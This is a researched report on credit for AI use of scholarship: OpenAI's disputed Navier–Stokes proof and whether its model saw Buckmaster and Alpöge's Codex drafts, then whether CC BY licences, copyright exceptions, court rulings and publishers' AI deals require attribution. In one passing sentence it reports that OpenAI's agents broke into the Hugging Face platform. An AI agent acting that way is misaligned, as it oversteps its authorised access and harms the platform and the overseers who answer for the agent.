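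Willison (2026) explains in a blog post that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex extensively. On 15 August they had a breakthrough on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. They published that work in a hurry the day before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI says its own effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It had the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after launching the first agents. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

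Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he asked OpenAI whether its model had access to these sessions or was trained on them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

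Buckmaster did make accusations about how OpenAI negotiated, and TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports both sides. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author, and describes a remark Bubeck made about Buckmaster's career as a threat. Bubeck denies trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work. He says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof, and has apologised for the career remark. The two men spoke on private calls, and neither account shows whether the drafts reached the model.

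OpenAI's position on that question changed within two days. It first said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening, OpenAI told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

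OpenAI's second answer is much stronger, and it covers the August breakthrough. But the version quoted in Smithsonian Magazine does not mention Alpöge's prompts or anything Buckmaster entered before early July, when the project was already many months old. OpenAI may have checked its records between the two statements, but an outsider cannot tell without knowing why the answer changed.

### Why similar proofs prove little here

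Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had solved the version of the problem with an external force, because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing that approach. But the approach had been published, and according to Quanta, both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy differed radically from the usual methods. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had told some groups of agents to try the versions with a force.

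Suppose, for illustration, that the agents had a 90% chance of taking this route if the drafts had reached the model and a 60% chance if they had only the published papers. The likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which is very weak evidence that the drafts reached the model. The similarity shows that both teams owe credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but not that one team used the other's drafts.

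The differences between the proofs don't settle the matter either. OpenAI points out that it solved the Euler problem without an external force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge used one. A model could still take a useful technique from their drafts and apply it to a different problem. Bubeck also says that OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. That makes it less likely that staff contributed the mathematics, but they could have pasted a document into a prompt without such expertise.

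Buckmaster has the drafts and OpenAI has published its proof, so he can usefully compare the two without OpenAI's help. If both contained the same odd lemma or mistake, found nowhere else in the published literature, the ratio would be high. Finding no match would mean little, since the agents could have rewritten whatever they used.

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, has a similar complaint about OpenAI's non-sofic group, one of the ten results from August. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he and a colleague had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT. Thom was surprised that Astra took the same approach he had, because most researchers favoured another. He asked OpenAI whether the training data included the chats and whether the system could access them. By his account, a researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom now calls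 the answer dishonest because, in his view, it dealt only with direct access. He does not claim to have proof and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

### What the logs would have to show

Since the drafts were unpublished, an outsider would have to trace how they got from Codex to the proof. Three routes are possible, and each would leave different records.

| Possible route | Records an outsider would need | OpenAI's answer |
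|---|---|---|
| Staff read the drafts and guided the agents | A list of who opened the pair's sessions, and every prompt that staff wrote | Nobody looked at the pair's prompts |
| Agents found the drafts while working | Logs of every file and page the agents opened | The agents did not see the work before publication |
| A model trained on the drafts | The training data for every version of the model, and the pair's account settings | First "cannot rule out", then "impossible" for Buckmaster's recent prompts |

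OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would help check the first route but not the other two. The third is the hardest to check because OpenAI was still training the model and switched its agents to a newer version while they were working on the proof. An auditor would need the training data for both versions. Finding the drafts in that data would prove that OpenAI had trained on them, but current methods for measuring the influence of training data are too unreliable to show whether the drafts affected the proof.

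An auditor could check the second route by indexing the agents' logs and searching them for distinctive phrases from the drafts. This is easier than the amount of material suggests, because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, roughly a thirty-fifth of the text that OLMoTrace searches in seconds. A long match from before 7 September, when the pair published, would be strong evidence.

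Courts can force a company to hand over such records. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million de-identified conversations. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* notes that OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs, so the parties were arguing only about how many it had to produce. But the publishers were already suing for copyright infringement. A mathematician whose complaint is about an idea would need a different claim, such as a breach of the terms under which OpenAI handles users' data. De-identified logs might also be useless if nobody could tell which sessions were Buckmaster's.

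An independent inspection would be quicker. OpenAI gave outside investigators supervised access to its records after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter to OpenAI that six days of access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, and that the investigators could not rule out errors. For the Codex drafts, Buckmaster and OpenAI could choose an inspector together, who would see the training data and the agents' logs but publish only the findings. That would protect other users' privacy and give Buckmaster an answer about training that doesn't depend on OpenAI's word.

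## Whether the Creative Commons Attribution licence binds AI training

Neither AGMAI nor Buckmaster can force OpenAI to do anything. An author who publishes under CC BY seems to be in a stronger position, because the licence makes credit a legal condition of reuse, and courts enforce it. A guide from the University of Saskatchewan lists decisions on Creative Commons licences from Spain, Germany, Israel, the United States and other countries, and none of the courts questioned whether the licences were enforceable. In *Philpot v. Independent Journal Review* (2024), a US appeals court ruled against a news site that had used a Creative Commons photograph without crediting the photographer as the licence required.

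The Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) only governs uses that need the copyright holder's permission. Whether AI training needs that permission depends on the country, and even where it does, the company may not owe anyone credit.

### What CC BY requires

Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International* is the legal text of the current version. It gives everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence to copy, share and adapt the work. In return, anyone who shares the work has to do the following:

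- keep the creator's name, the copyright notice, the licence notice and the disclaimer of warranties, if the licensor supplied them,
- keep a link to the original, where that is reasonably practicable,
- indicate any changes, and
- name the licence and link to it.

Users may meet these conditions "in any reasonable manner" based on the medium and context. Someone who reprints a figure would normally put the credit in the caption. The maker of a large anthology could print a list at the back, or link to a web page with the required information.

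These duties apply only to people who share the work. The licence defines sharing as providing material to the public in a way that needs permission, and copying a paper onto a company's own servers does not meet that definition. Creative Commons confirms that the attribution condition applies only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. So even in a country where training needs permission, CC BY grants it, and a company can train in private without crediting anyone.

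This makes CC BY weaker against AI companies than some stricter Creative Commons licences. The NonCommercial condition in CC BY-NC covers every use that needs permission, including private ones. In a country where training needs permission, an author who chose CC BY-NC could therefore object to commercial training that CC BY would allow.

Someone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically. Under version 4.0, they get it back if they correct the breach within 30 days of discovering it, although the author can still seek a remedy for the period before the correction. If a chatbot prints three paragraphs of a paper without credit, its developer has 30 days from finding out to fix the problem. A developer that does nothing can no longer rely on CC BY for that paper and needs another legal basis for copying it.

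### Why credit drops out when training is already lawful

The most important clause for AI covers exceptions to copyright, which let people quote, parody or analyse a work without asking. Where an exception covers a use, "this Public License does not apply", and the user can ignore its conditions. *Content mining*, Creative Commons' guide to text and data mining, draws the same conclusion for automated analysis.

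A Creative Commons licence can only add to what people may do with a work, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can a CC License Constrain Fair Use or Other Copyright Limitations* (2025) explains. If the law already allows a company to copy papers for training, the company doesn't need the author's permission, so it doesn't have to meet the licence's condition that it credit the author.

| What the company does | Does it need permission? | Does CC BY require credit? |
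|---|---|---|
| Copies the paper for training under a copyright exception | No | No |
| Copies the paper for training where no exception applies, and keeps the copy private | Yes, and CC BY gives it | No |
| Releases an answer that repeats a substantial passage | Usually | Yes, if permission is needed |
| Releases an answer that explains the paper's idea in new words | No | No |
| Lets the public download weights that contain a passage | Yes, if the law treats the weights as a copy and no exception applies | Yes, if permission is needed |

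A stricter licence doesn't help an author whose work falls under a copyright exception. Creative Commons (2025) warned that restrictive licences may stop people from translating a work without stopping companies from training on it. It held the same view in September 2026, when *CC License Guidance* added that the only guaranteed way to keep a work away from AI is not to share it.

### The European exceptions and the opt-out

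The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and authors cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Neither article requires the miner to credit anyone.

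The EU's AI Act assumes that Article 4 can cover the training of general-purpose models, though some scholars dispute this. German courts have applied the exceptions to a training dataset. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a dataset of image links and descriptions. He lost in Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The website hosting the picture had banned automated downloading in ordinary English, but the appeal judges did not accept this as a machine-readable reservation by the standards of 2021. They allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

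Putting CC BY on a paper does not opt it out of the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining. *CC Statement on the TDM Exception Art 4 DSM* (Lazarova, Margoni and colleagues, 2021) argues that both the wording and the purpose of the CC licences rule out treating them as an opt-out.

An author could add a separate machine-readable reservation, but would gain little. Article 4 would then no longer cover the paper, so a company would need permission to train on it commercially. CC BY already gives everyone that permission, and the author can't revoke it. The company could therefore still train on the paper, and the reservation would only bring back the duty to credit the author if the company later shared the text.

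The same is true in Britain, whose exception covers mining only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model there needs permission, and CC BY provides it.

### Fair use in the United States

American judges decide case by case whether copying is fair use. They consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November, the courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use.

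Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He stressed that he was not ruling Meta's training lawful in general, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* likewise describes both decisions as limited to their facts. Anthropic settled the claims about pirated books for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement was approved in July 2026, so no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case.

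The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for legal questions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it and took thousands of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters sells in its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), decided on 29 September, Judge Montgomery-Reeves held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

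Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, draws a broad lesson from the decision in his article *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) considers the decision a disservice to fair use. Mills goes further than Madigan, arguing that the decision rules out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That reading is too broad, because the court's summary of its decision rests on direct competition and a similar purpose. The judge also called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system only returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expect to test the court's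 reasoning in the pending AI cases almost immediately.

Even if Mills were right, researchers who publish under CC BY would benefit less than publishers. They have already licensed their papers to everyone for free, so they would struggle to show that an AI company had cost them licence fees. They could reasonably cite *Philpot* in response, since the photographer there won although anyone could have used his picture for free by naming him. But the news site in that case had simply published the photograph, which is much closer to reprinting a paper than to training on it. Research papers are also largely factual, which favours fair use.

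The decision in *Ross* would be more useful to a company that sells summaries of research if another company trained a competing search tool on them. The researchers who wrote the papers would get no credit from that lawsuit either.

### When a model has memorised the text

Memorisation gives authors a better argument, because a model that can reproduce a paper may contain a copy of it. In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can be a copy.

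The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models' weights contained the lyrics and that this was copying under copyright law. The text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and memorising lyrics goes beyond analysis. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

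In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court rejected the rest of the copyright claim, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce the pictures it was trained on is not an "infringing copy". The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

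A court could accept both the Munich and the London decisions and ask in each case whether the work can be recovered from the model. The Munich judges had seen the lyrics reproduced almost word for word, whereas the London judge worked on the basis that the model stored no pictures.

If other courts follow the Munich court, a company will need permission for any CC BY paper its model has memorised. CC BY could provide that permission, but the company would then owe the author credit whenever the public received the text, whether in an answer or in publicly downloadable model weights. This is the best argument that CC BY binds AI developers, but it covers few papers because models mostly memorise texts that recur many times in the training data.

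A company can also avoid breaching the licence by filtering its chatbot's answers. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) notes that developers block outputs that look too much like the training data, and that courts may take such precautions into account. A filter that stops a chatbot from quoting a paper also removes the author's best evidence that the company used the paper.

### The US ban on removing authors' names

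Section 1202 of the Copyright Act is the closest thing to a right of attribution in American law. It protects copyright management information, which includes the title, the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use, and therefore covers a CC BY notice. Intentionally removing this information without permission is illegal only if the person knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will enable or conceal copyright infringement.

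That last condition makes the claim depend on whether the training was fair use. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs also accused Meta of stripping copyright notices from their books before training. Two days after his main ruling, Chhabria rejected this claim because, if the training was fair use, there was no infringement to conceal. A Section 1202 claim therefore fails when the copying was lawful without a licence, which is also when CC BY does not bind.

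Judges have disagreed about other parts of the rule. Two judges in the same New York courthouse ruled differently on claims by news sites that OpenAI had removed their journalists' names from its training data. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed Raw Story's suit because the site had not shown that the removal caused it concrete harm. Judge Jed Rakoff let a similar claim by The Intercept go ahead.

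*Doe v. GitHub* is the closest case to a dispute over CC BY. Programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. Much of that code carries open-source licences that allow free reuse if anyone reusing it keeps the author's name and the licence notice. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the section 1202 claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. They appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If the law requires an identical copy, changing a few words would defeat most claims about research papers. Tigar let the programmers argue that the companies had breached the open-source licences as contracts. A researcher who published a paper under CC BY could try the same argument, but only for a use that no exception covers.

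A research author would also have to prove the removal. A developer can deliberately keep authors' names on papers, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. Filters that delete web links might remove the link to the licence, but the developer would reply that it was cleaning text, not hiding an infringement.

### Moral rights

Most other countries give authors a separate right to be named, which lawyers call a moral right. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors claim authorship of their works even after they have sold the copyright. In France the right never expires, and authors cannot give it up. The United States belongs to the convention, but its statutory right to be named covers only certain works of visual art.

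The moral right to be credited as an author has important gaps for researchers. In Britain, authors have to assert it before they can enforce it, and it doesn't apply to pieces written for newspapers, magazines or "similar periodicals", which arguably include academic journals. CC BY leaves moral rights in place, but the licensor agrees not to use them to block what the licence allows.

A French author could probably use her moral rights to object if a chatbot displayed several of her paragraphs under someone else's name. Her case against the training itself would be much weaker, because the public does not see the copy on the company's server. Moral rights are therefore useful in the same cases as CC BY, when recognisable text reaches the public.

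### Why the licence misses most of what scholars cite

Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so CC BY can't require credit for an argument like Smith's once a chatbot puts it in new words. The same goes for a theorem, a measurement, an experimental method or the discovery that a drug doesn't work.

A reader commenting on a post in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, explained in May 2026 that CC BY requires people to attribute a paper if they republish it, but not if they read it and use its ideas in a new experiment. Rick Anderson, the university librarian who wrote the post, agreed about ideas but pointed out that the requirement also covers translations and other adaptations.

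Researchers mostly cite papers for their findings, rarely for their wording. CC BY relies on copyright, which protects the wording but not the findings. This is a more basic limit on the licence than fair use or the European exceptions. Even if every court ruled that training needs permission, CC BY would not require an AI company to credit researchers when its model reported their results in different words.

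### An author who suspects that a model used her paper

Suppose Lee, an ecologist at an American university, published a paper under CC BY in 2022. A chatbot now explains her model of wetland flooding in phrases she recognises, without mentioning her. The licence sets out the duty to credit her and binds anyone who relies on it. She would have more difficulty proving a breach, showing that she may sue, and getting a worthwhile remedy.

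Lee first needs evidence of copying. UCL Press tells its authors that this is difficult when an answer combines a lot of information and doesn't quote directly. She could borrow the method of the district judge in the *Ross* case, who compared each training question with the Westlaw headnote and with the court opinion that the headnote summarised. For 2,243 headnotes, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Lee could compare the chatbot's answer with her paper and with other papers on wetland flooding. She has good evidence if the answer contains an unusual 60-word sentence that appears only in her paper, but no copyright claim if it shares only her model and a few technical terms.

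A researcher may not own the copyright in her paper. Some journals leave it with the author, while others take it over and issue the CC BY licence themselves. In the second case, the publisher would have to sue. It may see no reason to, and may even have given the AI company a separate licence.

If Lee does hold the copyright and the paper is an American work, she has to register it with the US Copyright Office before she can sue. The fee is small, but few academics think to register. She can claim statutory damages and legal fees only if she registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

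Without them, she can claim her actual losses and the company's profits from the infringement. Her losses are hard to see, since she offered the paper free of charge. As for profits, an average paper makes up about one part in 620 million of Olmo 3's training corpus. If a court divided profits by length of text, each billion dollars would give her

1,000,000,000 / 620,000,000 ≈ $1.61

A court could choose a different method, and the company would have to show which profits had nothing to do with her paper. But under any method, the award would probably not cover the cost of a federal lawsuit, which can easily reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

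Section 1202 allows higher damages, $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, and most courts do not require registration for it. But Lee would have to prove that someone intentionally removed her name or the licence notice, and that this helped to hide an infringement. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal at the Copyright Office, is cheap and can award up to $30,000 in total. However, the company can refuse to take part, in which case Lee would have to sue in federal court.

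Joining other authors would spread the cost, and the Anthropic settlement, which pays about $3,000 per book, shows that this can work. But the settlement covers only books that had an ISBN or an Amazon product number and were registered in time, so a journal article like Lee's would not have qualified.

The researcher's most realistic option is to email the company. If the chatbot printed a substantial passage of her work and no exception applies, her email starts the 30-day period for correcting the breach. The company can correct it by adding her name and a link, or by blocking the passage. She might get a citation within a month without a lawyer, but only for an answer that copied her words.

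Caroline Ball, who answered readers' questions with Decker in *Does Free to Read Mean Free to Train?* (2026), thinks enforcing Creative Commons terms is "practically impossible" unless the law forces companies to be open about their training data. Openness would solve Lee's problem of proof, but it would not give her a registration, a measurable loss or a right in her ideas.

### Would a list of authors be enough?

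Some people think the licence is unworkable for AI even where it applies. Anderson gives the example of an AI system that draws on 10,000 books, including 5,000 under CC BY, each by a different author. At ten words per credit, its answer would need 50,000 words of acknowledgements. Creative Commons has also warned that impractical requirements can stifle legitimate reuse, and that a developer may know a file's web address without knowing who wrote the text.

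This objection is weaker than it looks, because CC BY requires credit for text the public receives, not for every work the model learned from. An ordinary answer repeats substantial passages from few works, if any. Research papers are also easier to credit than most web pages because they name their authors at the top.

A company could credit all the papers it used by publishing a list. An entry with authors, title and link takes up roughly 200 characters, so a list of all 83.8 million academic documents in Olmo 3's corpus would come to about 17 gigabytes, or about 0.04% of the disk space that OLMoTrace needs. Readers could search the list in seconds, and the licence allows people to give credit by linking to a page with the required information.

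Creative Commons would accept even less. In its guidance for developers, it suggests that attribution for training could be a link to the source of the dataset, though it would prefer links to individual works where a chatbot retrieves them. It calls this guidance cautious because following it will often mean doing more than the law requires. But a link to a dataset's home page probably doesn't meet the terms of CC BY, because the linked page is supposed to contain the required information, including the creator's name. A searchable list of papers would meet that requirement.

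Martin Paul Eve, a scholar of academic publishing, is more pessimistic. According to Library Learning Space (2025), he suggests that neither open licences nor conventional copyright is likely to give academic work legal protection. If he is right, authors who abandon CC BY for "all rights reserved" will lose human readers and gain little protection from AI companies. The American rulings so far mostly support him, although *Ross* and the Munich judgment show that developers can lose.

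Eve sees more promise in share-alike licences, which require anyone who publishes an adaptation to release it on the same terms. For example, a large publisher that reused open material in a closed book would have to make the book open too. That could work for books, but it is hard to apply to AI. *Share Alike and ML*, a study from Amsterdam, identifies the difficulties of determining which uses in training and output involve copyright, whether those uses create an adaptation, and how the licence interacts with copyright exceptions. Anderson adds that purely AI-generated text has no copyright in the United States, so nobody can license it.

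### CC signals and goodwill

Creative Commons has looked for a way around these limits since June 2025, when it proposed CC signals, a set of labels creators can use to tell AI developers how they would like their work to be used. The draft had four signals, and creators could apply up to two of them to a file. They could use one to ask for credit. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this meant that developers should at least cite the training dataset, and that chatbots should cite and link to the content they used in an answer.

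A developer that ignores a signal breaks no law. The library guide *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* from the University of Aberdeen describes the signals as unenforceable under current copyright law, and Anderson calls them requests. An author who has granted everyone an irrevocable licence cannot narrow it later by adding a signal. The signals would work only if developers wanted to respect them or feared that ignoring them would damage their reputation.

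Creative Commons has accepted much of this criticism. In *Update on CC Signals* (2026), it reported clear community feedback that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It said it had not added an AI clause to CC BY because the licences deliberately avoid restricting anything that copyright leaves free, and because people rely on them to mean the same thing everywhere. Some of its supporters also regard any control beyond copyright as a betrayal of the open movement, while others consider it essential.

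*From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) sets out Creative Commons' new plan to make attribution a requirement and to develop a legal tool for libraries, archives and repositories. These institutions could use the tool to set conditions for bulk access to their collections, but public-interest uses would be exempt. Creative Commons met other open-knowledge organisations in Chicago in November 2026 to work on the tool and expects to release a first test version in early 2027.

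A repository's terms of access are a more promising approach, because they could require credit even where copyright law does not, and the repository can refuse access to a developer that rejects them. However, the terms would bind only the developers that agreed to them, and a company that can download the same CC BY paper from the author's own website has no need to agree.

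## Attribution clauses in publishers' deals and funders' conditions

When a repository makes developers accept its terms before they download papers, those terms form a contract, which can require credit where copyright can't. A company that has agreed to credit a researcher must do so even when its chatbot paraphrases her argument. Several large academic publishers have sold AI companies access to their archives since 2024, so they have had the chance to ask for such a clause.

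### What a strict clause would say

A company can drop a voluntary promise to cite at any time. The CC BY license is offered to everyone and has no provisions for checking compliance. In a contract, a particular company can agree to inspections and to specific consequences for a breach.

Suppose the publisher of Smith's 1975 article licenses its archive to a company whose chatbot will search it. A strict clause could answer the five questions like this:

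1. What is the duty? To show the authors, title and a link whenever an answer uses an article from the archive, even in new words.
2. Whom does it bind? The company that signed. The clause can also make the company impose the same duty on its business customers.
3. How would anyone notice a breach? An independent auditor may inspect a random sample of answers, with a record of the articles the chatbot fetched for each.
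4. Who may act on it? The publisher.
5. What is the sanction? A fixed sum for each answer without credit and, if the problem continues, loss of access.

If a contract fixes the sum in advance, nobody has to prove the loss from a missing credit, which would be very hard for an author like Lee. British and American courts generally enforce such sums unless they are out of proportion to the interest they protect.

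If the auditor checks 1,000 answers and finds 20 without credit, the true share of uncredited answers is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. If the chatbot gave five million answers from the archive that year, a rate of 2% would mean about 100,000 lacked credit, and at $1 each the company would owe $100,000.

A duty to credit training data would have to be simpler. The company could publish a list of the articles it received, which the publisher could check against its own records. A clause requiring it to name every article that influenced an answer would be unworkable, because influence scores are too unreliable for an auditor to tell whether the company had complied.

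### What publishers have disclosed

The best-known deal is between Microsoft and Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis. Informa announced it in a May 2024 trading update, reprinted as DirectorsTalk's *Informa PLC delivering growth and momentum, strong operating performance*. Microsoft agreed to pay more than $10 million for initial access and a further fee in each of the next three years. That July, the trade magazine The Bookseller reported that there was a second deal and that AI revenue was expected to exceed $75 million for 2024. Taylor & Francis would not name the second company, according to Omnibus' *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI*.

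Taylor & Francis told Times Higher Education that detailed citation was fundamental to the Microsoft agreement. Informa's own wording is weaker, describing "limits on verbatim text extracts" and "alignment on the importance of detailed citation references". The limits are a restriction that Microsoft could break, but the "alignment" is hardly a duty, since a company can agree that citations are important without providing any. The partners also planned to develop "automated citation referencing", but Informa did not say whether this would put authors' names in the answers of Microsoft's chatbot.

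Wiley announced a $23 million deal with an unnamed technology company in June 2024. A post in The Scholarly Kitchen put Wiley's first two deals at a combined $44 million, or 2.35% of its annual revenue, and reported no citation clause in either.

Other publishers have described their general terms, including the German-Dutch publisher De Gruyter Brill in *Information for authors on artificial intelligence* and Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, in *AI guidance for our communities and partners*. Oxford University Press's *New pilot launched to connect trusted scholarship with AI-powered research* (2026) describes a trial at three universities that runs from October to December 2026.

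| Publisher | Credit for text shown to users | Credit for training |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis | "Alignment" with Microsoft on the importance of citations | None disclosed |
| Wiley (2024 deals) | None reported | None reported |
| Springer Nature | Required for sufficiently specific content, such as article summaries | Considers it "not practical" to credit every work |
| De Gruyter Brill | Required if the company wants to quote | Accepts training without it |
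| Oxford University Press | Answers cite articles and link to them | Outside the scope of the trial |

De Gruyter Brill lets an AI company quote from its books only if the company can show that it will credit authors properly. Otherwise, the publisher insists that the company use the books "for training purposes only". This prevents quotations without a name attached, but it has the odd result of freeing companies that are bad at attribution from the duty to attribute, since their models can still explain the authors' ideas without naming them.

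Springer Nature's concern about practicality is reasonable if credit means naming every contributing work in every answer. But a public list of the licensed works would be practical, and neither publisher mentions asking for one. De Gruyter Brill says confidentiality clauses will usually stop it from sharing details of its agreements.

Publishers have a business reason to care more about links than about credit for training, because links bring readers to their websites and credit for training might not. Oxford University Press presents its trial partly as a response to "zero-click" searches, in which people read an AI answer without visiting the source.

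### A connection the publisher controls

The Oxford trial connects ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to the press's collection. Selected students and researchers at Harvard, Oxford and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania can ask questions about works their institution has bought or subscribed to. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to fetch material from outside databases.

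This could make a citation clause much easier to check. The chatbot's requests go through a server that the press developed with its platform provider, so the press can keep its own record of the articles fetched and doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's. The press would still need a sample of the answers to find out which of those articles the chatbot cited.

In Padilla's *Maintaining Truth in a Generative AI Era*, a research library administrator recommends that libraries experiment with such connections. Padilla also warns about the staff time needed to set up and maintain them. These connections seem to be the best route to enforceable citation that publishers and libraries have now, but they only help with papers the chatbot looks up.

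### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 brief

Todd Carpenter, who heads the American standards organisation NISO, proposed a stricter rule in 2024, urging publishers in The Scholarly Kitchen to sign only AI licences that explicitly required attribution. He doubted that most users would demand citations or that many authors would sue over breaches of CC BY, and concluded that licences were probably the best tool. One reader objected that the same passage often appears in several places, and asked whether an AI system should cite all of them, including "those quoting the quotes".

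The proposal did not become a general rule. The research organisation Ithaka S+R began tracking the deals that October in its *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* and found no standard terms. It listed whether AI answers would link back to the scholarly record as unsettled. By June 2026, Logue had counted more than 90 publicly disclosed deals across professional publishing (*Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker*, 2026). Some contracts may contain the clause Carpenter wanted, but outsiders can't read them.

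In March 2026 the publishers' association STM, whose members publish about 60% of all journal articles, issued a brief on research content in generative AI. STM (2026) describes the scholarly norm much as AGMAI did for mathematics, with a citation always present and pointing to the first, verified source. But STM lists how an AI system would identify that source as a topic for discussion, and concedes that it is one of the harder topics. STM also acknowledges that many of its recommendations may apply more directly to how a system handles a question and displays the answer than to training.

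STM's *Toward Responsible Use of Research Content in Generative AI* is a consultation document, so it binds neither STM's members nor AI companies. STM wants any outcome to include "consequences for non-compliance", but it proposes no penalty and leaves open how companies could show accountability "in an auditable way". The association was still inviting feedback on the document in November 2026.

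STM's members could publish a model clause and let each publisher decide whether to use it. If the members jointly refused to sell to companies that rejected it, they might break competition law, given how much of the market they control.

### Inspections and the end of a contract

A publisher who commented on Schonfeld's *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to LLMs* (2024) had been assured that an AI company would use its content purely for learning, but did not know how anyone would monitor this. None of the public descriptions of these deals mentions a right to inspect the AI company's records. Springer Nature says that "measures are put in place" to keep companies within the agreed scope, but does not explain them. The contracts may contain audit rights, but authors have no way of knowing because the contracts are confidential.

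Ending the contract is a good sanction for retrieval because the chatbot can no longer search the archive once the publisher closes the connection. Springer Nature requires companies to stop hosting and processing its content when a licence ends, and De Gruyter Brill seeks the removal of its content.

This comes too late once a model has been trained. Deleting Smith's article from the company's servers doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and retraining a large model without one publisher's archive would be extremely expensive. A publisher that wants credit for training should therefore deliver its archive in instalments, holding back each one until the company has published a list of the works it already has. Microsoft's yearly payments don't give Informa this leverage unless Informa can also withhold new material.

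### Why authors and taxpayers cannot enforce the clause

Smith's contract is with her publisher, which has a separate contract with the AI company. If the chatbot leaves out her name, normally only the publisher can bring a claim under that second contract, and it may not want to annoy a customer that pays it millions.

An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract term. English law allows it if the contract says so or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider, though commercial contracts often exclude this right. American courts similarly ask whether the parties intended to benefit the outsider. One sentence in a contract could therefore give authors the right to enforce a credit clause. AI companies would probably resist it, because a large archive has hundreds of thousands of authors.

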